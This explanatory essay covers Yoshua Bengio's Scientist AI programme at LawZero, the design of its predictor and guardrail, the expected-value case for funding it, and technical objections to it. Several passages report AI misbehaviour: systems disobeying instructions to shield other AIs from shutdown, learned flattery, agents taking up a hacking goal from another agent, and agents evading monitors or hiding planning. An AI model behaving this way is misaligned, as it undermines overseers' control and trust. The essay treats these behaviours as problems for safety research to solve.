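# Expected-value arguments for funding safe-by-design AI research with uncertain odds

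## Scientist AI, safe-by-design research and expected value

Safe-by-design research aims to make artificial intelligence safe through how it is built and trained, without relying on later correction. The leading AI companies mostly train a capable system first and then try to make it safer through testing, further training and monitoring, all of which count as incremental safety work. Scientist AI is a safe-by-design programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. It is based at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal that Bengio launched in June 2025. At the launch, LawZero (2025) said its nonprofit form was meant to insulate it from market and government pressures that could compromise safety.

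In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, Bengio said that the stakes make it irrational not to try Scientist AI, even with no guarantee that it will work. This is an expected-value argument: an uncertain chance of a very large benefit can justify a cost.

### Agents and goals nobody chose

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts to reach goals. A chatbot that looks up a train time is barely an agent, while a system that buys the ticket, notices a cancellation and rebooks is much closer to one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives examples of the first two.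 A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code, and a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the intelligence while restricting the actions and removing the preferences.

The worry about today's AI systems is that training gives them preferences nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces these preferences to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a very large body of human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model picks up those goals along with the patterns in their writing, including the wish to survive. Bengio's favourite example, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, comes from experiments in which AI systems disobeyed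 instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Bengio suspects imitation because the systems gain no obvious reward by doing this, while humans do protect their own kind.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can reward the wrong behaviour. Human raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and a model that trains on their approval learns to flatter. Even when the score is correct, a model can learn the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe a video game in which an agent earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. A system that stays switched on and controls more resources can also reach almost any goal more easily, so training for a harmless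 goal may produce self-preservation and power-seeking as means to it. Researchers call these instrumental goals.

The flattery and the coin game are direct observations. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, so agents can act on goals that no human set. It is less clear which part of training is to blame, and Bengio offers his account as a set of hypotheses. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, expected more danger from the companies' deliberate effort to train proactive agents than from imitation, while Bengio worries about both. Bengio concedes that the companies' own fixes might work, but his case for an alternative needs only a real chance that they fail.

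### From tagged text to a probability

Scientist AI would start from much the same raw text as current language models. It would differ in how software labels that text and in what the network learns to do with it.

The first step is to label the training data. Most sentences are recorded as "someone said X", with a note of who said it, where and when. A much smaller group, made up of direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems, is recorded as "X is true". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as a fact, and a forecast of 1.5°C of global warming by 2035 as someone's claim. With this labelling, the record is true even when the sentence itself is false. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun circles the Earth, though a record that he wrote so is true.

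The core of the system is the predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. It is trained to look for the best explanation of the records. Suppose one record reads "someone said the Earth is flat". The network must assign a probability to the Earth being flat and also consider other causes of the statement, such as the writer belonging to a group that shares the belief. Statisticians call such unobserved causes latent variables. A thousand more flat-Earth posts need not raise the probability of a flat Earth, because a statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that people would make it more often if the claim were true than if it were false.

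The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating some starting assumptions on all the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior P₀ for the starting assumptions and a set Dₙ of n labelled records for the data, so the posterior is Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). For a statement y in a context x, the predictor's answer Q(y | x) should come as close as possible to Pₙ(y | x).

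A user can then put a question in the "X is true" form. In LawZero's illustration, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05, meaning a 5% probability of rain that day. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but they are for how a text will continue.

Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens in the world after its release. LawZero explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the team's results. He can always be right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. Rewarding a predictor for future accuracy would similarly encourage it to steer events. LawZero would instead train its predictor only to fit a fixed set of past data. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked, since it could treat them like any other events.

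Much of this is still a plan. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the labelling but supply no finished algorithm. They also assume that the "X is true" form keeps its meaning in subjects such as psychology or history, where almost all the text consists of people's claims, and they say that experiments must check this. Their theorem bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor also holds only under certain conditions.

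### What LawZero wants to use it for

The earliest use would be as a guardrail that blocks a proposed action if the predictor estimates that its probability of causing harm is above a set threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before the user sees that number, the surrounding software has the predictor estimate the probability of harm if the answer is given and if it is withheld. The first estimate is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets no prediction. Where to set the threshold depends on how much risk people will accept, and Bengio thinks society should decide it.

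The same check could sit between another company's agent and the outside world and examine each action before it happens. Companies already use monitors of this sort, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever agent may outwit a small monitor, while a full-sized language model may be as untrustworthy as the agent it watches. The proposed guardrail has limits too, because an agent trained by somebody else could learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and choose actions that get past it. LawZero could also build an early version by adapting an existing model, which is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees, since those require training from scratch. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one layer of defence, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

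The system could also help scientists by proposing hypotheses and estimating which experiment would best distinguish between two rival theories. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

The most ambitious plan is to make Scientist AI the base of a safer agent. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while respecting a safety goal, then choose an action on that basis. A single network would supply both the choice of action and the estimate of harm. Bengio argues that training the two together can keep the agent away from situations where the harm estimate is unreliable, which a guardrail on someone else's agent cannot do.

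This is a change from the original proposal. In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues called a strictly non-agentic system the safest form of AI, and they listed turning Scientist AI into an agent among the dangers to guard against. They wanted the system to help researchers find out whether anyone could build a safe superintelligent agent at all. They mentioned an agent version only once, in a sentence about guardrails, as a possible starting point for stronger guarantees. Fornasiere and colleagues were still describing a non-agentic system in March 2026. In the 80,000 Hours interview, however, Bengio named an agent as the next step after the guardrail because, he said, the world is demanding and building agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from July, lists agent versions among current research directions.

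The change matters to prospective donors because the agent, the product with the largest market, has the least published support. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can cover the agent, but the theorem in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor and explicitly excludes agents that others build on it.

Scientist AI is one safe-by-design approach. Other researchers want mathematical proof that a system meets a formal specification, an exact statement of what the system may and may not do. Bengio objects that somebody would first have to write harm as a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't, which he considers essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved.

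### Expected value and the next dollar

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a broken laptop is worth nothing now but would be worth $300 if repaired, and a technician charges $40 for a repair that succeeds one time in five. The expected value of the repair is 0.2 × $300 + 0.8 × $0 = $60, which is $20 more than the fee. The repair will probably fail, but it is still worth buying for an owner who can afford to lose $40.

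Now suppose that a second $40 would pay for more hours of work and raise the chance of success from 20% to 25%. Those five percentage points are worth 0.05 × $300 = $15. This is the marginal value of the second payment, meaning the expected value it adds. The second payment therefore returns less than 38 cents per dollar, while the average return on both payments is about 94 cents per dollar ($75 expected from $80 spent). Someone who has already decided on the first payment should consider only the marginal return when deciding on the second.

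Neglectedness is how little money and effort a problem or approach already receives. Donors care about it because people tend to take the most promising steps first, so early dollars often achieve more than later ones. But neglectedness is only a clue to the value of additional funding, since some approaches receive little because they are unlikely to work.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money, people or computing power. If the owner could instead spend the $40 on a battery certain to revive a second laptop worth $70, the long-shot repair would be the wrong purchase, even though its expected value exceeds its price.

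In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put an expected-value calculation to Bengio as the reasoning of the many researchers who work on existing systems. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fixing the worst faults in current AI would cut it to 10%, the gain is 40 percentage points. A far better design that took the risk from 10% to zero would add only 10 points. Bengio replied that the last step is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, and that the world should try both. The logarithmic scale does not help his case in terms of expected value, because a 10-point reduction is worth the same whatever the starting risk. His case for trying both is stronger, because Wiblin's figures assume that the fixes come first and succeed. If they fail and the risk stays at 50%, a new design that worked could be worth as much as 50 points. Wiblin's figures also give the total effect of each approach,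 whereas a donor has to ask what one more dollar would add to either.

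## The argument for funding, written as a calculation

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave several reasons for funding Scientist AI. He considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable. He thinks it would be "irrational not to give it a shot", partly because some theory suggests that the design could work. He also said that people should be cautious because nobody knows whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 90%. And he called it "foolish" to put all the money into one approach, the companies' patches to their current systems.

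These remarks contain four arguments, based on expected value, precaution, a maximum tolerable risk, and diversification. All four favour acting on AI risk, but they differ on what to do, and a donor can accept one without accepting the others.

### Four arguments in one interview

Bengio argues from expected value when he calls Scientist AI a worthwhile bet. He had already written in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention because the harm could be so large. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answered critics who likened this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because even a tiny chance of heaven or hell outweighs everything else. He replied that the chance of catastrophe is not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher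 gave a 5% probability to extinction-level harm from AI. He added that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite.

That answers the critics, but it concerns only the probability of the catastrophe. A donor to LawZero also needs the probability that the money prevents it, which is bound to be much smaller. Anyone who argues from expected value has to accept that the donor should decline if success is unlikely enough or another project would do more with the same money.

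In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio said that extreme severity combined with unknown likelihood calls for the precautionary principle. He compared AI with geoengineering, where people hold back from altering the atmosphere because climate models are not good enough to show that it would do more good than harm.

Decision theory and the precautionary principle can recommend different actions, although Bengio wrote in his earlier essay that the first leads to the second. Someone calculating expected value can handle an unknown probability by averaging over the possibilities. If 0.1%, 1% and 90% seem equally plausible, they can use the average, about 30%. Someone following the precautionary principle avoids the potentially disastrous action without calculating an average.

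For geoengineering, precaution means leaving the atmosphere alone. Bengio accepts the equivalent for AI, which is not building dangerous systems. He wrote that if companies and countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AI, and solving the technical problem would not be absolutely necessary. He wants research because competition makes such restraint unlikely. But precaution alone is not a reason to choose Scientist AI over other work. A donor persuaded by it could equally fund work on verifying treaties between countries that distrust each other, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours also receives too little research.

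In his third argument, Bengio sets a limit on how much risk people should tolerate, but the limit varies. In the interview he rejected a 1% chance of disaster. He also said that safety near superintelligence should be on the scale of 99.999%, a failure rate of one in 100,000, and that he would not be happy with any probability of doom above 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction means 80,000 expected deaths, while a 10⁻²⁰ risk means practically none. When Wiblin said he would settle for about 99%, because AI could also help reduce other dangers, Bengio replied that his 99.999% covered only deceptive behaviour. Wiblin was weighing one risk against another, which an expected-value calculation requires and a fixed limit does not allow.

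A limit on acceptable risk can reverse the ranking of two projects. The fixes in Wiblin's example, which cut the risk from 50% to 10%, do well in expected value. But 10% is still far above 1%, so someone who cares only about staying under the limit would value them only as a way to gain time. A design that could bring the risk close to zero would look far better. The case for safe-by-design research is strongest here. But if the design has a one-in-ten chance of working, nine times in ten the donor's money leaves the risk unchanged. Anyone who could not accept a 1% risk would put more effort into stopping or delaying the dangerous systems than into a project that will probably fail.

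Diversification is the most modest of the four. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people in any organisation, himself included, want to feel good about their work and so become too optimistic about it. If everyone backs the same method, they may all make the same mistake.

Investors diversify to protect themselves from ruin, but a donor trying to save as many lives as possible has no such reason to prefer two middling projects to one good one. Variety helps the donor when the projects would fail for different reasons. Suppose patches have a 60% chance of being enough. A second team working on patches would usually fail when the first did, and might raise the overall chance of success to 62%. A different design with only a 10% chance of working, regardless of how the patches fare, would succeed in a tenth of the remaining 40% of cases and raise the overall chance to 64%, twice the gain from the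 second team.

The size of that advantage depends on how independent the failures are. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural networks and much the same text as today's systems, so the two could share some weaknesses. The argument for variety also supports any other approach that differs from patching. Bengio sees few other paths, though he mentions research in which AI systems debate each other.

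Expected value is the only way for a donor to compare spending a billion dollars on Scientist AI with spending it on something else. To calculate it, the donor has to put numbers on the steps between the money and the averted catastrophe.

### From a grant to a smaller risk

For Scientist AI to prevent a catastrophe, the design has to work, it has to be ready before other systems do the damage, and somebody has to use it. Even then it would remove only part of the danger. The expected benefit is therefore a product:

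P(design works) × P(in time, given that it works) × P(used, given both) × share of baseline risk removed × baseline risk × value of avoiding the catastrophe

The donor then compares the result with the cost and the opportunity cost.

The words "given that" matter because the steps depend on one another. Companies are much more likely to adopt a design that has been shown to work than one that is still mostly theoretical. Bengio expects most of them to want a method that offers both safety and capability, and Wiblin added that this would depend on the price. A donor who used today's odds of adoption, when nothing has been built yet, would count the doubt about the design twice.

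Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody funds this research, so it already reflects whatever the companies' own patches achieve. The better those patches work, the less risk is left for Scientist AI to remove. Wiblin's best guess in the interview was that the patches are more likely than not to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, although he wanted odds of 90% or 99%.

The share of that risk which Scientist AI could remove depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The design addresses AI that acts on its own goals, but it would not stop people from using an obedient AI to seize power. Bengio now thinks a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. That is partly because he believes he has found a way to avoid loss of control, so his ranking is weak evidence about a world without Scientist AI. Still, if the baseline includes both dangers, even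 a perfect design would leave much of the risk in place.

The cost is uncertain too. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. He expected hundreds of millions more, mainly from governments, and thought that would pay for a proof of concept. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, which he hopes companies, governments or philanthropists will provide once they have seen the evidence. A donor who pays only for the proof of concept can account for those later billions either by adding them to the cost or by lowering the probability of use to reflect the chance that nobody provides them.

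### Nobody has published the odds

No proponent, funder or critic of Scientist AI appears to have published a numerical estimate of its chance of success. They have expressed confidence or doubt only in words, and Bengio's wording has changed quickly. In his April 2025 talk, he said it was "not obvious" that researchers could build a capable AI without agency. By January 2026 he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible, according to the *Fortune* article *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He also told Goldman that he was increasingly sure it could happen in "a reasonable number of years", and admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

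Bengio credits the change to about eight months of mathematical work. That work includes a very small probability, which is the chance of a dangerous predictor in the theorem of Bengio and colleagues. It isn't the missing number, because it doesn't measure whether LawZero can meet the theorem's conditions, keep the system competitive or finish on time. For example, a programme could have a one-in-ten chance of producing its system, even if the finished system would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

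The largest funders haven't given odds either. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the programme, and LawZero (2026) described the money as a sign of "strong confidence" in its technical approach. But the ministers it quoted talked mostly about national control over AI, good jobs and technological sovereignty. A government can get some of those benefits even if Scientist AI never prevents a catastrophe, so the size of the grant is weak evidence of how likely the funders think it is to prevent one.

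Critics have given just as few numbers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the plan "not doable", mainly because its author doubts that a system can learn cause and effect without acting on the world. Yet the author would like to see the short-term guardrail built and expects Bengio's group to contribute something valuable. These judgements are compatible because the plan could "work" in several senses. A guardrail that catches some dangerous requests is much easier to build than a superintelligent system nobody needs to fear. The guardrail would also remove less of the risk, so a donor should not multiply its chance of success by the benefits of the full system.

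Baseline risk is the only probability in the product with published figures, and those figures are opinions. Besides the survey's 5%, Wiblin recalled that Bengio gave a figure of 20% in 2023. Bengio now declines to update it because, he says, there are no data from which to calculate it.

### A worked example

The inputs below are illustrative guesses that neither LawZero nor its critics have endorsed. Suppose the design has a 10% chance of working. If it works, it has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and if it arrives in time, a 30% chance of being used. If used, it would remove half of a 10% baseline risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. The programme costs US$1 billion. The second column cuts each of the five probability inputs to a third and leaves the lives and the cost unchanged.

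| | Base example | Five inputs cut to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Design works | 10% | 3.3% |
| In time, given that it works | 30% | 10% |
| Used, given both | 30% | 10% |
| Share of baseline risk removed | 50% | 16.7% |
| Baseline risk | 10% | 3.3% |
| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | 0.045 | 0.00019 |
| Expected lives saved | 3.6 million | about 15,000 |
| Cost per expected life saved | about $280 | about $67,500 |

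The 3.6 million lives saved is an average, and no single outcome is close to it. In the base example, the chance that the design works, arrives in time and gets used is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%. More than 99% of the time, the billion dollars has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. In the remaining cases it lowers that risk from 10% to 5%, and the catastrophe usually would not have happened even without the funding. The money therefore prevents extinction about once in 2,200 tries. The cost per life is low only because preventing extinction would save 8 billion lives.

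In the second column, the cost per life is 243 (3⁵) times as high. None of the changes is drastic. Two people who put the design's chance of working at 3% and 10% would probably both call it a long shot. But errors in a product multiply, and someone who is somewhat too hopeful about one step may well be too hopeful about all of them. That tendency needs its own correction.

All five inputs have the same proportional effect on the cost per life. Cutting any one of them to a third triples it, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges deserve the most study. The first four inputs cannot exceed 100%, so they could make the benefit at most about 220 times as large as in the base example, but they could make it smaller by any factor.

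A donor who cannot choose between the columns should average the lives saved rather than the two costs per life, whose midpoint is about $34,000. If both columns are equally likely to be right, the programme saves about 1.8 million lives in expectation, at roughly $550 each. Even if the hopeful column has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the cost is about $2,700 per life, because that column contains nearly all of the lives. The case for funding is therefore hard to defeat with general doubt. A critic has to show that the hopeful figures are close to impossible, or that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

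Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people who have learned to think in numbers can cope with odds of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at around one in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them. The base example, at one in 2,200, is well within both ranges. The second column comes to about one in 540,000, which is less likely than the odds the first essay suggests people can cope with, but still likelier than one in a million. However, many everyday one-in-a-million figures come from counting accidents, while the odds here come from multiplying five guesses and can look far more precise than any of them.

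The comparison with other uses of the money depends on whether the alternative targets the same catastrophe. If it does, the baseline risk and the 8 billion lives appear on both sides and cancel out. In the base example, the billion dollars removes 0.45% of the baseline risk (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5), so another AI safety project with the same budget is the better choice if it would remove more than that. Two donors who agree on what share of the risk each project would remove should choose the same project, even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. Their disagreement matters if the alternative is unrelated to AI, such as preventing malaria. At a baseline of 1%, the base example costs about $2,800 per expected life saved, and at 50% it costs about $56.

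## The probability that the design works

The 10% chance that the design works, used in the worked example, was a guess. A better estimate has to start from what must be true for Scientist AI to be both accurate and safe. Bengio and colleagues give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they argue for accuracy and safety separately, answer objections to both, and describe evidence that would count against them.

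Safety depends partly on accuracy, because a guardrail relies on estimates of harm. With unlimited training, accuracy might be nearly enough, since the predictor would reach its target, the Bayesian posterior, and its estimates would be as good as the data allowed. Real training stops before that point and leaves errors, so Bengio and colleagues also need an argument that those errors will not combine into something like a plan.

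### What accuracy requires

The data must be labelled correctly, but Bengio and colleagues have published only requirements for the labels. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would label the data source by source, for example by accepting a whole database of machine-checked proofs as fact. He also said that a small percentage of errors would make little difference, which is plausible if the errors are scattered. Deliberate tampering is a harder problem, and the paper assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result.

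The phrase "X is true" must also keep its meaning outside mathematics and measurement. The network has to estimate whether X is true whenever it explains why someone said X, so it gets practice with claims about psychology or politics even though nobody supplies the answers. Bengio and colleagues expect it to settle on real facts because one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages.

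The network could instead learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would agree that X". The two meanings almost always give the same answer, but they differ when the experts are wrong or have been deceived, which is when a guardrail matters most. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out when its training data mostly show what people say. Asked after a talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025). The 2026 paper concedes that the problem is only partly solved, since a network may hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

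Finally, training has to bring the predictor close to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and the accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. One of these results concerns overconfidence, which at a tolerance of 0.1 means giving a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or making the same mistake near zero. Bengio and colleagues show that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues if the predictor converges on the posterior, which they assume. They don't estimate how rare the failures would be in a network that someone could afford to train.

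### Training without a stake in the outcome

Consequence-invariance is the paper's name for the rule behind the footballer example, that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. The rule applies to the engineers' choices as well as to the algorithm. If they released two versions of the network and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often, they would be selecting for effects on the world. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule for the same reason. The engineers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

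The mathematical version of the rule uses symmetry. If the starting assumptions treat two futures as equally likely, training must treat a predictor the same way as its counterpart with those futures swapped. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts can nudge it. One predictor might steer the number towards +5 and its counterpart towards −5, and training that obeys the rule does not favor either.

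Bengio and colleagues point out limits to this protection. Zero is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out a predictor that steers towards zero. They also say that outsiders would find it difficult to test the mathematical version of the rule from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how that version relates to the plain-language one.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

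Bengio argues that training that doesn't reward causing harm is extremely unlikely to produce a harmful predictor by accident, and uses the board game Go to illustrate this. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game needs about 100 good moves, a random player makes them all with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that deceived people into a catastrophe would likewise need a long run of well-chosen errors.

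The 2026 paper applies the idea to a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, the guardrail might have to let through 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of possible predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If a single misconception, such as the belief that agreeing with a distressed person is always kind, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors held it, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and their theorem does not rely on independence. In an appendix, they also accept that dangerous predictors can be far less rare if the harmful errors happen to lie along the directions in which networks commonly go wrong.

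### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

νₜ(𝒜) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- H, which all the other terms depend on, is a harmful event that the designers choose in advance, such as the system copying itself to an outside server.
- A_safe is the largest increase in the log-odds of H that the designers will accept over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).
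- 𝒜 is the set of dangerous predictors, meaning those that would exceed A_safe even with the guardrail in place.
- νₜ is the distribution of predictors that training could have produced by step t, given its random elements. νₜ(𝒜) is therefore the probability that the predictor at that step is dangerous.
- R_shell is a share of dangerous predictors before training. To find it, sort randomly initialised networks into groups by their loss, a score for how far each is from the posterior, and take the group with the largest dangerous share.
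- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the limit would be 100%, which offers no protection. The proof takes only a few lines once both quantities are given, so the safety case depends on those quantities being small. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that serious harm would be "astronomically unlikely". The paper gives no corresponding figure, because neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

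Experiments could refute the claim more easily than confirm it. Bengio and colleagues propose searching among predictors with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little, because the search might have missed them. Counting the dangerous predictors in a random sample of networks won't work, since random networks almost never have a low loss and people would want to use only low-loss predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics instead.

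The safety case also depends on the guardrail being adequate over time. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and a series of acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of H by up to 0.01, which multiplies the odds by about 1.01. If the increases add, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The authors say that developers must check or assume that the total stays below A_safe.

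### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem defines danger using the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. If the data contain no hint that a new compound is toxic, a predictor that rates it harmless is not dangerous in the theorem's sense, even though people could die. The paper does not cover honest mistakes of this kind, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, or the interaction of several predictors. LawZero accordingly describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

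A predictor adapted from an existing language model would lose the guarantee, because R_shell describes random networks that cannot yet do anything. A language model has already learned from human writing and may have picked up some of the writers' goals, and nobody knows how common dangerous predictors are near that starting point. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an adapted model would probably be fine anyway. Evidence for that would have to come from the model's measured behaviour, as it does for the companies' own models.

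### Technical objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that two things may be correlated because either causes the other, because something else causes both, or because of how the data was selected. More data of the same kind does not show which explanation is correct. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people's claims about causes are usually right. The author answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

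The objection is too strong as a claim about what is possible, because the training data would include experiments that people have already run. A reader can learn from the results of a randomised drug trial without having taken part in running it. Bengio makes a similar point about practical skills. When Wiblin recalled that knowledgeable AI models once struggled to navigate a web page, Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next.

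A weaker version of the objection still holds. An AI that chooses its own experiments can directly collect the evidence it lacks, while the predictor has to wait for someone else to collect it. Bengio proposes that software use the predictor to choose the most informative experiment, with the guardrail checking for harm. That could recover much of the lost speed, but the resulting system is an agent, which the theorem does not cover.

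Ambiguous language is a different problem, because a question about "harm" can have several readings and the predictor might choose the wrong one. Bengio replies that an honest predictor would spread its probability across the readings. Suppose a request has two possible readings, one with a 90% probability and a 0.1% risk of harm, and the other with a 10% probability and a 40% risk. The combined risk is about 4%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the request.

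This protects people but makes the system less useful. Many ordinary requests have some unlikely but harmful reading, and people would soon switch off a guardrail that blocked them all. Wiblin worried that the system might answer "I don't know" all the time in subjects where it had few facts. Bengio said that he wants this humility in serious safety questions. The design therefore has to be certain often enough to be useful, as well as uncertain when it should be, and the safety theorem doesn't establish how often it would be certain.

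A third group of critics argue that an accurate question-answerer already has most of what an agent needs, because anyone can ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action. The LessWrong essay adds that a question such as how to cure cancer could produce a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Bengio accepts that the conversion is easy and plans to make it himself, with a guardrail that checks the safety of each action. In the cancer example, the guardrail would also estimate the harm from releasing the list. But he admits that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. A predictor that works as intended could therefore still make a dangerous agent easier to build.

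The most direct objection to the theorem is that selecting for accuracy may itself produce goals. Good forecasting takes a kind of planning, such as deciding which explanations to examine, and a network that learns to plan might begin to plan for something other than accuracy. The coin-seeking game agent acquired a goal that its reward did not specify. Even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare among random networks, training could still find them, as it finds accurate predictors, which are also extremely rare. C_bad could be enormous if the features that make a predictor accurate also make it more likely to be dangerous.

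Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would struggle to stay hidden. For difficult questions, the system proposes intermediate statements in plain language and estimates the probability of each. A planner would have to show up in those statements or keep making errors that raise the loss. They also require training to give meaningful weight to questions about safety, so that errors on those questions raise the loss enough to matter. Still, nobody can look up the correct posterior for most such questions. Training therefore has to catch errors largely through inconsistencies between answers, and a planner that kept its answers consistent would be harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs outside language could remain hidden, and they rely on the rarity argument for those cases.

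### What experiments have shown so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, is about existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by masking some of that activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed. The models came from three families and had 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All could easily locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy.

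Developers sometimes use the same kind of masking during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. This possibility strengthens the case for looking beyond today's methods, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would do better.

Bengio also told 80,000 Hours about an unpublished finding. When LawZero fine-tuned models with publicly available weights, most did worse on standard benchmarks, whatever the new training material was. He suspects the models' developers had trained them too closely to the tests. Until LawZero finds a way around this, it will struggle to show that its training preserves a model's abilities, because scores may fall for reasons unrelated to that training.

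*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a study from outside LawZero, tested whether current models give consistent probabilities without any Scientist AI training. This consistency is one property the design depends on. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives the source a 70% chance of being careful. It also gives a particular report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The report's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent.

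Potash asked each of seven models 1,590 such questions, in separate conversations so that no answer could influence another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from their own calculations by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Others were much less consistent on complicated claims with only verbal evidence, such as "most sources are careful". Rewording the question and averaging the answers would remove some of the inconsistency, but in several models part of it persisted across wordings.

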